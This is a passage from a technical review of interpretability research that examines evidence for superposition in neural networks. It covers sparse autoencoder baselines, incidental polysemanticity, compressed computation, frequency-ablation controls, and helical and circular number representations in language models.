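Korznikov and colleagues applied the idea to sparse autoencoders trained on real language models. They froze the decoder's directions at random values, or froze the encoder at random values, or let the decoder's directions move only within a cosine similarity of 0.8 of their random starting points. The constrained autoencoders came close to fully trained ones:

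| Measure | Constrained | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy of written descriptions at predicting when a latent fires | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Accuracy of predicting a concept from one latent | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact about a subject without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

These results make high scores weaker evidence of identification, but the constrained autoencoders were less random than they sound. A direction that keeps a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its starting point can still move up to 37 degrees. That is far enough to reach a similarity of about 0.6 with almost any target, while two random directions in the main model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

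The explained variance of 0.79 and the score of 0.73 for changing facts both come from this looser constraint. With completely frozen directions, explained variance fell to 0.58 and the score for changing facts fell to about 0.6. Predicting a concept from one latent was less sensitive to freezing. At one sparsity setting, frozen and trained directions both scored 0.70. With more than 70,000 latents to choose from, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance.

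Other tests separate trained autoencoders from random ones more clearly. Shi and colleagues cite work on how GPT-2 small predicts which of two people in a sentence received something. The test was whether editing a few latents had the same effect as changing the names in the sentence, and autoencoders with a frozen random decoder did much worse than trained ones.

### Are the recovered features still useful?

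Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, not of the method itself. A latent can reliably detect something without matching one of the network's own features. On the circle, the latent for 0 fires on 0 and nothing else, whichever description of the layer is correct.

Interventions are harder. Setting that latent to zero moves the activation to the centre of the circle, which represents no number. Leaving it on and also turning on the latent for 1 gives a vector almost twice as long as any the network normally produces. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this is one reason steering with single latents is often ineffective, and that moving along the curve would work better.

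The best-controlled success that Shi and colleagues report is an edit to a classifier that Marks and colleagues trained to predict people's professions from short biographies. In the training data, gender predicted profession perfectly. A person read descriptions of the 67 latents in a small language model that most affected the classifier, and switched off the 55 that seemed irrelevant to profession. On balanced data, accuracy for the worst-served group rose from 24.4% to 76.0%. Switching off 55 random latents left it at 24.4%. The test covered only one task and one misleading cue, and the person knew what to look for.

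For concepts that the analyst can name in advance, simpler methods usually do better than autoencoder latents. In a comparison across 500 concepts, supervised directions detected the concepts more accurately than autoencoder latents. For steering, on a scale from 0 to 2 that also counted fluency and following instructions, prompting scored 0.894, mean-difference directions 0.239 and autoencoder latents 0.165. Part of the gap came from choosing the wrong latents. When a later study used labelled examples to select latents, steering with them came close to a standard fine-tuning method but still trailed prompting.

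Sparse autoencoders have a clearer advantage when nobody knows which concepts to look for, because they can produce candidate concepts without labels. The comparisons on named concepts do not measure that advantage.

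## Which tests rule out other explanations?

A layer that represents more features than it has dimensions should have polysemantic neurons, overlapping feature directions and a lower loss than one neuron per feature allows, but each of these also has other causes. The table lists five rival explanations, each with an observation that would differ if the layer used superposition.

| Rival explanation | What it can look like | What separates it from packing |
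|---|---|---|
| Rotated orthogonal features | Every neuron responds to several features | Changing one feature leaves the readings of the others unchanged |
| Chance sharing of neurons | Two unrelated features on one neuron | The layer has at least as many dimensions as features, and some neurons are unused |
| One feature with several dimensions | Many directions crowded into a plane | The supposed features never occur together, and a few coordinates determine them all |
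| Linear mixing in the target | A lower loss than one neuron per feature allows | The advantage disappears after retraining without the mixing |
| Structure from the analyst's basis | A few strong frequencies, or neurons that seem to combine unrelated concepts | Another basis or another list of features describes the network at least as well |

The test in the first row needs only two inputs that differ in one feature. If another feature's reading changes, the two features' directions overlap, but the layer isn't necessarily packed, as the 60-degree pair shows.

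For the third row, the researcher needs inputs in which two of the supposed features occur together. Months can occur together, since a passage can mention both March and June, but a residue can't be both 3 and 6. If no input could combine two of the features, the activations alone can't show which explanation is correct, as with the twelve points on a circle.

The fifth row includes the choice of what to count as a feature. Suppose a neuron responds to "bank" both when it means a lender and when it means a riverside. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) point out in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* that standard measures would count this as two concepts compressed into one neuron, when the neuron may be responding to the word itself. They compared uses of the same word with different meanings against different words with the same meaning. The shared word consistently produced more overlap than the shared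 meaning, so part of the measured superposition was a single feature, the form of the word, that the analyst had not listed.

### Sharing by chance

The one-neuron code $f_1 - f_2$ can appear even in a layer with plenty of room. Lecomte and colleagues, in *Incidental polysemanticity*, trained an autoencoder like the one in the toy models, with $n$ features and at least as many neurons, $m$. It had no biases, each input contained exactly one active feature, and a penalty of strength $\lambda$ on the absolute activations encouraged sparse codes. The loss is

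$$L = \sum_i \Big[\big(1 - \|w_i\|^2\big)^2 + \sum_{j\neq i}\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\langle w_i, w_j\rangle\big)^2 + \lambda\|w_i\|_1\Big].$$

A network can minimise this loss by giving every feature its own neuron. It does equally well if two features share a neuron with weights of opposite sign, because the ReLU removes their negative inner product.

The random starting weights largely determine which neuron a feature ends up on. Ignoring interference and a constant factor, the size of feature $i$'s weight on neuron $k$ changes at the rate

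$$\big(1-\|w_i\|^2\big)\,|w_{ik}| - \lambda.$$

A feature's weights above $\lambda/(1-\|w_i\|^2)$ grow and the others shrink. As its weight vector $w_i$ gets longer, this threshold rises until only the largest weight is left. If two features have their largest weights on the same neuron and those weights have the same sign, the features interfere, and at least one of them stops using that neuron. If the signs are opposite, nothing pushes the features onto different neurons, and the neuron ends up representing both.

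This predicts the number of shared neurons. Two features favour the same neuron with probability $1/m$, and half of those pairs have opposite signs. There are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so about $n^2/(4m)$ neurons should carry two features. For 256 features, that is 64 shared neurons in a layer of 256 and four in a layer of 4,096. Lecomte and colleagues trained networks across this range and found that the formula held and that the factor of 1/4 was fairly accurate.

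Such a pair even meets the definition of superposition that Prieto and colleagues use, since the two directions overlap and a ReLU decoder recovers both values. Only an examination of the whole layer can show that it had enough neurons. If a layer has 256 neurons for 256 features and 64 of the neurons carry two features each, another 64 carry none. We would not expect a layer that was short of neurons to leave any unused.

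Widening the layer is a second test. A shortage of neurons ends once the layer has as many neurons as features, but sharing by chance declines only in proportion to $1/m$, where $m$ is the number of neurons. For 256 features, the expected number of shared neurons doesn't fall below one until the layer has more than 16,384 neurons. Lecomte and colleagues also suggest splitting a shared neuron into two copies, halving each copy's outgoing weights, adding a little noise and continuing to train. If the sharing was accidental, each copy might take over one feature. They reported no experiment on this.

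It is unclear how common chance sharing is outside this model. Its inputs never contain two features at once, so the cancellation in $f_1 - f_2$ never causes an error. A reader of the post predicted that polysemanticity would drop sharply, perhaps to zero, if features occurred independently and often enough. Most networks are also trained without a penalty on activations, although the workshop paper *What Causes Polysemanticity?* reports that noise in the neurons can have the same effect as the penalty.

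### Did 50 neurons compute 100 functions?

The network's loss is misleading in the fourth row of the table. The best-documented case began with a network that Braun and colleagues built to test parameter decomposition. It receives 100 sparse inputs between $-1$ and 1 and has to output $x_i + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$ for each. A fixed random matrix $W_E$ first embeds the inputs in 1,000 dimensions, giving each a unit-length direction. A layer of 50 ReLU neurons reads from this space and writes back to it, a skip connection adds the embedded inputs to the result, and $W_E^\top$ maps the sum to the outputs.

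With one neuron per function, a network could compute 50 of the ReLUs exactly and would have to ignore the rest. An ignored input has an average squared error, when it is active, of

$$\frac12\int_{-1}^{1}\mathrm{ReLU}(x)^2\,dx = \frac16,$$

so this naive solution has an average loss of 0.0833 per feature. The trained network had a lower loss. Braun and colleagues described it as performing more computations than it has neurons, which they called compressed computation. They left open whether it was computation in superposition, partly because they suspected that it depended less on sparse inputs than it should.

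Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to the skip connection. It should pass each input straight to its own output, but random directions in 1,000 dimensions overlap slightly, so it delivers $W_E^\top W_E x$ instead of $x$. The neurons have to make up the difference. Their real target is

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + Mx, \qquad M = I - W_E^\top W_E.$$

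The diagonal of $M$ is zero, and its other entries typically have a magnitude of about 0.03, so each label contains a small amount of every other active input.

A case with two inputs and one neuron shows how this can reward sharing. Let one input at a time be active, with value 1 or $-1$, and let both off-diagonal entries of $M$ be $\mu$. When $x_1 = 1$ the target is $(1, \mu)$, and when $x_1 = -1$ it is $(0, -\mu)$. Suppose the neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$ and sends $(1+\mu)/2$ times the result to both outputs. Over the four possible inputs, its total squared error is

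$$(1-\mu)^2 + 2\mu^2.$$

Without mixing, the shared neuron's error is 1, the same as for a neuron that handles $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$. The error falls to 2/3 at $\mu = 1/3$ and rises above 1 beyond $\mu = 2/3$. Yet the neuron gives identical outputs for $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 1$, so it can't be computing the two ReLUs separately, and its advantage comes entirely from the mixing.

To test this explanation on the full problem, Bhagat and colleagues trained the 50 neurons directly on $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + Mx$ and varied $M$. They reproduced the original results with the embedding's own $M$. With $M = 0$ and sparse inputs, the network's loss no longer fell below 0.0833. The advantage returned when they filled $M$ with random numbers, so it didn't depend on anything special about the embedding. The loss fell as the standard deviation of those numbers increased to about 0.03, then rose at larger values.

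Another possible explanation was that noisy labels helped training find a solution in superposition that would also work on clean labels. To test this, Bhagat and colleagues took a network trained with mixing and continued its training with $M = 0$. Its loss went straight back to the naive level.

The weights supported the same conclusion. The neurons' read and write directions lay mostly in the space spanned by the 50 strongest singular vectors of $I + M$. In the two-input case, the strongest one is proportional to $(1, 1)$, which is the direction the shared neuron uses. Bhagat and colleagues also built weights from a factorisation of $M$ alone. These beat the naive loss over a range of noise levels but didn't match the trained network, whose weights were sparser. That gap leaves some doubt, which justifies the "probably" in the paper's title.

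### What the clean-label test could not show

The result for $M = 0$ was probably unavoidable. The outputs are weighted sums of 50 activations, so they lie in a 50-dimensional space whatever the neurons compute. Because the 100 targets are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the limit on linear decoders implies that at least 50 targets' worth of variance stays unexplained.

The naive solution almost reaches this limit. Its loss on each ignored target is the target's mean square instead of its variance. The two differ by the square of the target's mean, which a constant offset in the output would recover. The offset can reduce the naive loss by only 0.75% if each input is active 2% of the time, but by 37.5% if every input is always active. This fits Bhagat and colleagues' results with dense inputs, where networks did beat 0.0833 on clean labels. Those networks computed about half of the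 functions with one neuron each and approximated an offset for the others, and a hand-built version did as well or better.

The control with $M = 0$ correctly identifies the source of the original advantage. It doesn't show that 50 neurons can't share 100 functions, because sharing them would barely reduce such a network's squared error.

### A shared code under a different loss

In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) minimised the fourth power of the error instead of its square. They removed the skip connection, so the labels were clean, and trained 50 neurons without biases on 100 inputs, each active 2% of the time. Heimersheim also worked on the two earlier studies.

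One error of size 1 adds as much to a squared-error loss as 100 errors of size 0.1. With a fourth-power loss, those 100 small errors together add only a hundredth as much as the large one. Sharing neurons replaces a few large errors with many small ones, so the fourth-power loss favours it.

Training with squared error again produced the naive solution, but with the fourth power of the error, the network handled all 100 features about equally well. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured this evenness by dividing the standard deviation of the features' errors by the mean error. The ratio was 0.999 for squared error and between 0.028 and 0.046 for the five larger exponents they tried, from 2.5 to 8, so the result doesn't require an exponent of exactly four.

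The input weights fell into two groups, around 0.34 and $-0.02$. The neurons with large weights from a feature form that feature's codeword. Each codeword had five to seven neurons, and each neuron belonged to 10 to 12 codewords, so two codewords shared about half a neuron on average. The output weights were close to a scaled pseudoinverse of the input weights. An active feature's output reached only about 81% of the correct value, but lower outputs also reduce leakage into the many inactive features whose codewords share a neuron with its codeword.

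To check that the codeword identifies the feature, the researchers took the activations that feature $i$ produced on its own codeword and placed them on the codeword of feature $j$. Output $j$ was then the largest for every pair of features with codewords of equal length. This rules out a code in which two features use the same neurons and differ only in how strongly they activate them. However, a network with one neuron per feature would also pass this test, so the evidence that features share neurons comes from the codewords' overlap. The test also checks only which output is largest, not whether its value is correct.

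A harder test is to rebuild the network from its description. Let $C$ be the table of codewords, with a 1 wherever a feature uses a neuron and a 0 elsewhere. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim set

$$W_{\text{in}} = \alpha\,C^\top + \beta\,(1 - C^\top), \qquad W_{\text{out}} = \gamma\,W_{\text{in}}^{+},$$

where $W_{\text{in}}^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse, and fitted only the three numbers $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$. They also tried codewords that they had designed themselves:

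| Network | Fourth-power loss, relative to the trained network |
|---|---|
| Trained codewords, three fitted numbers | 1.13 |
| Designed codewords of five neurons, overlaps minimised | 1.12 |
| Random codewords of five neurons | 1.90 |
| Half the features exact, an offset for the rest | about 26 |
| Half the features exact, the rest ignored | about 28 |
| Random network | about 56 |

It therefore hardly matters which neurons are in a codeword, as long as the codewords overlap little. The large ratios at the bottom of the table exaggerate the differences in error, because the loss raises errors to the fourth power. A loss 28 times lower means typical errors are about 2.3 times smaller. The limit from the last section also applies, so the network's total squared error can't be meaningfully lower than that of the naive solution.

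This is still much stronger evidence than the original loss advantage. The labels contain no mixing, the baseline includes an offset, and a simple description of the shared code comes close to the trained network's performance. Some of the remaining gap comes from differences among the large weights. Neurons that belong to more codewords have smaller weights, which explains about two thirds of the variation in those weights. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim don't fully understand the rest.

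They found the same solution when they restored the random embedding in 1,000 dimensions. With 1,000 features and 500 neurons, the errors were again spread evenly, but the researchers didn't examine that network's codewords. These results cover only one hidden layer and one task. They show that training can produce shared computation when the loss rewards it, but not how often this happens with more common losses.

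### Keeping and removing frequencies

In a network that adds $a$ and $b$ modulo $p$, the main rival explanation is the one in the last row of the table. An analyst can write any weights or logits as a sum of waves, so they also have to show that the network depends on the particular frequencies they name. Nanda and colleagues introduced two measures for this, after writing the logits as waves in $a$ and $b$ and identifying five key frequencies. For the restricted loss, they kept only the constant term and the terms that make up $\cos\omega(a+b)$ and $\sin\omega(a+b)$ at those five frequencies. For the excluded loss, they deleted only the key frequencies.

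An analyst needs both a low restricted loss, which shows that the key frequencies are enough to give the right answers, and a high excluded loss, which shows that the remaining terms are not enough, because a network with two redundant sets of frequencies could score well with either set alone. Removing frequencies one at a time would miss this redundancy, as it nearly did in Rangamani's recurrent network.

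Nanda and colleagues also applied the measures to earlier stages of training. They found that the addition circuit formed gradually while the network still failed on unseen pairs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that researchers usually derive such measures from the finished network and then apply them to earlier stages. The measures can therefore track the frequencies that the finished network uses, but would miss an early circuit that used others.

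The division into key and other frequencies is also less clean in some tasks. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) repeated the tests on several kinds of modular arithmetic. In modular addition, the other frequencies had a negligible effect on the loss. In modular subtraction, removing some of the non-key frequencies made the restricted loss worse. However, an increase of only a billionth was enough for a frequency to be counted, so being counted doesn't show that it matters much.

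None of these tests shows how much damage removing any other frequencies would do. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, added that control. Their networks had two hidden layers of 256 ReLU neurons and learned addition modulo 31 from 60% of the pairs. They ranked the 15 frequencies by their power in the first-layer weights, then kept or removed the strongest $k$, always leaving the constant term in place. For comparison they did the same with $k$ random frequencies, using 20 random draws for each of five networks. With standard training, the test accuracies were:

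| Frequencies kept or removed | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the strongest | 23% | 57% | 86% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Keep random ones | 10% | 21% | 40% | 58% | 76% | 90% |
| Remove the strongest | 83% | 44% | 19% | 6% | 2% | 2% |
| Remove random ones | 94% | 83% | 62% | 44% | 27% | 13% |

Twelve random frequencies preserve 90% accuracy here, so finding 12 frequencies that do so doesn't show that those 12 are special. The most informative comparison is between sets of the same size. Removing the six strongest frequencies leaves the nine weakest, which reach 19% accuracy, while nine random frequencies would reach between 58% and 76%. This shows that the network relies more on its strongest frequencies than on the others.

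The number of frequencies a network relies on depends on how it was trained. Sager and colleagues also trained networks with a rule that gives every first-layer neuron a gradient of the same size. In these networks, keeping the six strongest frequencies preserved only 69% accuracy, compared with 43% for six random ones. They spread the same kind of computation over more frequencies.

The random control removes the same number of frequencies but less power, so it changes the network less than removing the strongest frequencies does. A stricter control would remove as much power as the strongest frequencies contain, but from random directions. If that did as much damage, the result would be weak evidence that the network depends on those frequencies in particular.

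### What frequency tests leave open

Keeping or removing frequencies can't show whether a network uses the clock or the pizza circuit, because both rely on the same frequencies. Fitting each circuit's formula to the logits can also easily mislead. Sager and colleagues generated artificial logits from each formula and found that each formula explained 81% of the variance in the logits generated from the other.

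Two other checks did distinguish the pizza from the clock. Adding the pizza's waves to the clock's improved the fit by 19 percentage points for artificial pizza logits, but by at most 0.12 points for the trained networks. The trained networks also scored at least 0.976 on the measure that Zhong and colleagues used to identify the pizza, on which pizza networks score low. These networks receive the two inputs side by side, as did the perceptrons in which Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found a torus, so it is not surprising that they did not learn the pizza.

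Another of their results is weaker than it looks. Sager and colleagues fitted a sum of waves in $a+b-c$ to the logits on the training pairs alone, and the fitted function gave the right answer for every held-out pair. If the fit includes all 15 frequencies, any network that gets its training pairs right would give this result, even one that has only memorised them, because the analyst's choice of basis already contains the rule for addition. The best fit with all 15 frequencies is the average logit at each value of $a+b-c$ (or its symmetric part, if the fit uses only cosines). On every training pair the logit is highest where $a+b-c = 0$, so the average is highest there too, and the fitted function always gives $c = a+b$.

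The share of variance that the waves explain is more informative, because memorising the training pairs would not make a network's logits follow the waves on other pairs. The waves explained 57% of the variance with standard training and 42% with equalised gradients, so much of it remains unexplained. Sager and colleagues found that the remainder correlated at only about 0.24 between networks with different starting weights, so it probably isn't a second algorithm that they all share.

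Frequency removal also cannot show whether the frequencies are in superposition, because waves of different frequencies are uncorrelated over the full table of inputs whether or not the hidden layer stores them in perpendicular planes. To test for overlap, a researcher would have to change one frequency's cosine and sine in the activations and check whether the readings of the other frequencies change.

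### A checklist for a new network

The cheapest checks come first, since any of the early ones may settle the matter.

1. Write down the candidate features, the class of decoder and the tolerance before inspecting any neurons. Include mundane features, such as which word appears in the text.
2. Work out exactly what the trained layer has to produce. A skip connection or a fixed embedding can add terms to the target. If it does, retrain without them.
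3. Calculate the best loss that a network could reach without sharing neurons, allowing for constant offsets. Then check whether sharing could lower the loss at all. If it couldn't, finding no sharing is uninformative.
4. Change one feature at a time and record the readings of the others. If they stay the same, the directions don't overlap, no matter how mixed the neurons look.
5. Count the features that the decoder recovers on new inputs, and compare the count with the number of dimensions. If there was room for all of them, look for unused neurons and retrain with wider layers and different starting weights.
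6. Find inputs in which two of the supposed features occur together. If none can exist, consider whether they are values of a single feature.
7. Repeat the measurements on an untrained network and in at least one other plausible basis. For numbers, try a straight line as well as waves.
8. Remove the proposed features, then keep only those features, and compare both results with random sets of equal number and equal strength. If the features have codewords, transplant activations between them.
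9. Build a replacement for the layer from the description alone and measure how much of the performance it recovers. If two descriptions do equally well, look for a neuron or an input on which they disagree, as researchers eventually had to do for cosets and matrices.

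## Do large language models pack features and frequencies this way?

The checks in the last section start from a list of candidate features. Such a list is easy to write for numbers and dates, and researchers have found periodic representations of both in several language models. Researchers have no such list for nearly everything else, so the evidence about packing there is much more indirect.

### Periodic components in ordinary addition

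Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, found periodic components in GPT-2-XL, an older language model with 48 layers and about 1.5 billion parameters. Ordinary addition doesn't wrap around, so a network has no obvious need for circles to do it. They fine-tuned the model to add numbers up to 260, phrased as questions in English, until it got 99.7% of held-out questions right. Each number was a single token, the unit of text the model reads.

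They converted the output of each attention layer and each MLP layer (the transformer's layers of neurons) into logits for the possible answers, then took the Fourier transform of those logits. The transforms for both kinds of layer had strong peaks near periods of 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, where the period is the distance between neighbouring crests of a wave. For 15 + 93, the layer 33 MLP favoured even numbers and the layer 45 MLP favoured numbers ending in 8. The MLPs also had strong long-period components, which favoured answers of roughly the right size.

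To test whether the model depends on these components, Zhou and colleagues filtered them out of the layers' outputs. One filter removed all periods longer than 10.4, and the other removed the rest. Accuracy fell as follows:

| Layers filtered | Long periods removed | Short periods removed |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| MLP | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

The errors fit this division of labour. Filtering the long periods out of the MLPs produced errors of 10, 50 or 100, which left the last digit correct. Filtering the short periods out of the attention layers produced errors of less than 6. However, the filters remove whole bands of frequencies, so these accuracies don't show how much the model relies on the four strong periods in particular.

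The periodic components seem to come from pretraining on text. When Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2-XL on addition alone, from random weights, it had no such peaks and reached 94.4% accuracy. The smaller GPT-2 reached 54% from random weights, but 100% in all five runs when it started with frozen number embeddings from the pretrained model. Those embeddings have peaks at the same four periods, but they also contain anything else learned in pretraining, so the result doesn't show how much the periodic part contributed.

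### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three larger models without fine-tuning them: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. On sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, the models were right 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of the time. Kantamneni and Tegmark modelled the activation vector for a number $a$ as

$$h_a = C\,B(a), \qquad B(a) = \Big(a,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T}\ \text{ for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100\Big).$$

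A circle combined with a straight line makes a helix, and here four circles share one line. In the notation of the earlier sections, with $p = 100$, the periods correspond to frequencies 50, 20, 10 and 1. The matrix $C$ has nine columns, one direction per component, but only eight contribute, because $\sin(\pi a)$ is zero for every whole number $a$.

Does the model use this structure? The researchers ran GPT-J on a sum with the wrong first number and replaced the activation for that number with a fitted version of the right one. They then measured how much the logit of the right answer rose. At the best layer for each fit, the average rises were:

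| Replacement | Rise in the correct logit |
|---|---|
| The real activation | 8.34 |
| Helix | 7.21 |
| The four circles without the line | 6.83 |
| First nine principal components | 6.13 |
| Ninth-degree polynomial | 3.09 |

The helix recovered about 86% of the effect of the real activation. It still outperformed the principal components when the researchers fitted it on 80% of the numbers and tested it on the rest. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no useful effect, so the formula isn't flexible enough to fit arbitrary data. Removing the helix's directions did about as much damage as removing the whole activation.

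The same fit was less successful on other tasks. It did better than the principal components on subtracting 23, but worse on integer division, multiplying by 1.5 and a simple equation. So GPT-J's representation of numbers contains structure that the helix leaves out.

Several frequencies can share GPT-J's activation vector without overlapping, since the helix takes up only eight of 4,096 dimensions. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the helix's directions are mostly perpendicular, except those for the line and the sine with period 100. These two functions have a correlation of −0.78 over the numbers 0 to 99, which makes it harder for a regression to separate their directions. Relative to each other, the frequencies are therefore close to what this reference calls multiplexing without superposition. Unrelated features could still overlap with them, because Kantamneni and Tegmark compared the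 helix's directions only with each other.

### How much of the addition does the helix explain?

A helix could score answers in the same way as the networks that add modulo $p$. If the four circles had equal weight, an answer that is off by $\delta$ would score lower than the right one by

$$\sum_{T} \Big(1 - \cos\frac{2\pi\delta}{T}\Big).$$

This is 2.88 for an error of 1 but 0.19 for an error of 10, because the periods 2, 5 and 10 all divide 10. It is zero for an error of 100, so the line or a longer period has to separate answers that are 100 apart.

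GPT-J's mistakes have this pattern. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7% were 10 too small and 27.9% were 10 too large. Failing to carry would also produce answers that are 10 too small, but such errors were not significantly more common when the last digits required a carry. Zhou and colleagues found that all the errors of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were multiples of 10 and suggested that those models use periodic components too. That evidence is much weaker, since nobody outside OpenAI can inspect the models' activations and a slip in the tens digit would also produce an error that is a multiple of 10.

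Adding along a line fitted to GPT-J's number representations is too imprecise for exact sums. Kantamneni and Tegmark's fit had an $R^2$ of 0.997, which corresponds to a typical error of about 1.6 for numbers from 0 to 99. Adding along this line gave the right answer less than 20% of the time for sums below 100, while GPT-J was right more than 80% of the time.

They also traced where GPT-J does the addition. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two numbers' helices to the last position. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 produce a helix for $a+b$, and later layers convert it into logits. About 1% of the neurons were enough to get 80% of the prompts right. Replacing those neurons' inputs with fitted waves preserved roughly three quarters of their performance.

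Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the clock algorithm, but their evidence doesn't distinguish it from the pizza algorithm. Both end with the cosine and sine of $a+b$ but compute them differently, and the researchers could not isolate that computation. The helix for $a+b$ also fitted less well in Llama3.1-8B, the most accurate of the three models. They suspect that Llama uses additional methods, perhaps because its MLPs multiply pairs of signals. Nikankin and colleagues argued in 2024 that language models do arithmetic with a collection of heuristics in specific neurons instead of one algorithm. The two views may be compatible, since a neuron that favours every answer ending in 8 could count as a heuristic or as part of a wave.

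All these results concern short sums in which each number is one token. Models such as Gemma-2-9B, which tokenize each digit separately, need some further way to combine the digits.

### Days and months on circles

The months lay on a circle in the toy models of word co-occurrence. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, 2025) found similar circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B without choosing concepts in advance. They began with sparse autoencoders, which tend to divide a circle among many latents with similar directions. So they grouped latents by direction, reconstructed the activations from one group at a time and examined the principal components of the result.

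Some groups formed circles with the days of the week or the months in calendar order. GPT-2 also had one for the years of the twentieth century. To rank the groups automatically, Engels and colleagues asked whether each shape could be split into simpler parts. They call a feature irreducible if no rotation separates it into two independent parts or into parts that are never active together. A circle is irreducible because the cosine and sine of an angle are uncorrelated but not independent. They therefore count it as one two-dimensional feature, whereas earlier sections counted the cosine and sine separately. Among 1,000 groups in GPT-2, the circles for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th.

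To test whether models compute with the circles, the researchers used prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of the 49 weekday prompts and 125 of the 144 month prompts correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 has the circles too, but it got only 8 and 10 right, about what guessing would give. Finding a circle therefore doesn't show that a model can compute with it.

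For the intervention, Engels and colleagues first trained a linear probe to map the activation for the day to its point on a circle. They then moved that point to a different day and set the rest of the activation to its average over all prompts. In early layers of Mistral and Llama, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the new day. The circle intervention usually worked better than replacing the first five principal components.

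The plane found by the sparse autoencoder was nearly as effective. In layer 8 of Mistral, the new answer's logit ended up 2.01 above the old one's, compared with 2.58 for the probe trained on these prompts. When the researchers applied both to layer 6 without retraining, the autoencoder's plane still gave a difference of 2.32, while the probe had no useful effect. This suggests that the autoencoder found a more general direction than the probe did.

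One frequency is enough for this task in principle, although the margin falls from 0.38 with seven days to 0.13 with twelve months. The interventions show that Mistral and Llama use the day's position on the circle, but not how the models add the second number to it.

### One curved feature or many separate ones?

The seven points on the circle could also be seven separate features in one plane. Engels and colleagues moved the activation to many positions inside and around the circle and found that Mistral's answer depended mainly on the angle. A network with seven separate directions could behave similarly by selecting the day whose direction is closest to the activation.

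They therefore looked for inputs that belong between the points. In Mistral, "very late on Monday" landed nearer to Tuesday than "Monday" did, and "very early" landed nearer to Sunday. In a similar test on numbers, Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a circle of period 100 without any numbers ending in 3, and the omitted numbers landed roughly where they should. These results support the idea of a feature manifold, a curve or surface on which position represents a value. They don't fully exclude separate features, because "very late on Monday" could activate both a Monday feature and a Tuesday feature.

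Any count of packed features depends on what is chosen as a feature. For example, an idealised helix occupies eight dimensions. If its features are the eight coordinates, its packing degree is 1. The same activations have a packing degree of 12.5 if the features are the hundred properties "the number is 0", "the number is 1" and so on, because a linear decoder with a ReLU can recover all of them.

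Engels and colleagues propose a version of superposition in which a model can pack circles or other small shapes, each in its own subspace, with only slight overlap between subspaces. Their evidence is preliminary. They found few shapes they could interpret, and they don't know whether others are rare, have more than two dimensions or go undetected by their method. More recent studies of sparse autoencoders on curved features, described earlier, show that the method could plausibly fail.

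### What the width of a model predicts

Earlier evidence about packing in language models often came from individual neurons. In 2023 Gurnee and colleagues found context neurons, which respond to a general property of the text, such as being in French. Ablating one of them harmed predictions mainly on text with that property. This shows that some neurons are largely dedicated to one feature, but a layer can have dedicated neurons for its most important features and still pack the rest together, as the toy autoencoders did.

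Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, studied whole models instead. They began with the toy autoencoder, giving its features unequal frequencies and using positive or negative weight decay to control how many features it represents. If the network drops its rarest features, the loss is the total frequency of those features, so the loss depends on the data. If the $i$th most common feature has frequency proportional to $1/i^\alpha$ with $\alpha > 1$, this loss falls roughly as $1/m^{\alpha-1}$, where $m$ is the number of dimensions.

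When the network represents every feature, most of the loss comes from interference instead. The average squared overlap between well-spread directions is about $1/m$, so the loss also falls as $1/m$. This scaling held for a wide range of feature frequencies. For steep distributions, where the rare features dominate the error, the exponent rose to about $2(\alpha-1)$.

To test the prediction on real models, Liu and colleagues treated each token as a feature. They used four families of open models, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The feature directions were the rows of the output matrix, which has one row per token and turns the final activations into logits. The average squared overlap between rows was roughly $1/m$. They fitted the models' losses with

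$$L = \frac{C}{m^{\alpha_m}} + L_0,$$

where $L_0$ is the part that doesn't depend on width. The fitted exponent was $0.91 \pm 0.04$, compared with a prediction of 1. Doubling the width would thus remove 47% of the width-dependent loss instead of the predicted 50%. Token frequencies have $\alpha$ close to 1, for which a network that dropped rare tokens should improve far more slowly with width. The result is therefore evidence against that alternative.

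It is weaker evidence for packing inside the model. The measured overlaps could hardly have been much lower, because with 50,000 tokens and 4,096 dimensions, the smallest possible average squared overlap is only 8% below the $1/m$ of random directions. The measurement rules out an output matrix whose rows are tightly clustered, but any well-spread set of rows would produce similar overlaps.

Wider models also tend to be deeper, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that part of the loss should come from how the layers process text. They don't know how that part depends on depth, but they argue that if designers balance width and depth well, it should shrink at a similar rate to the part that depends on width, which would preserve the exponent. Another theory, in which many noisy parts of the network do the same job and their errors average out, also predicts $1/m$, but Liu and colleagues think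 it applies mainly to networks with excess capacity.

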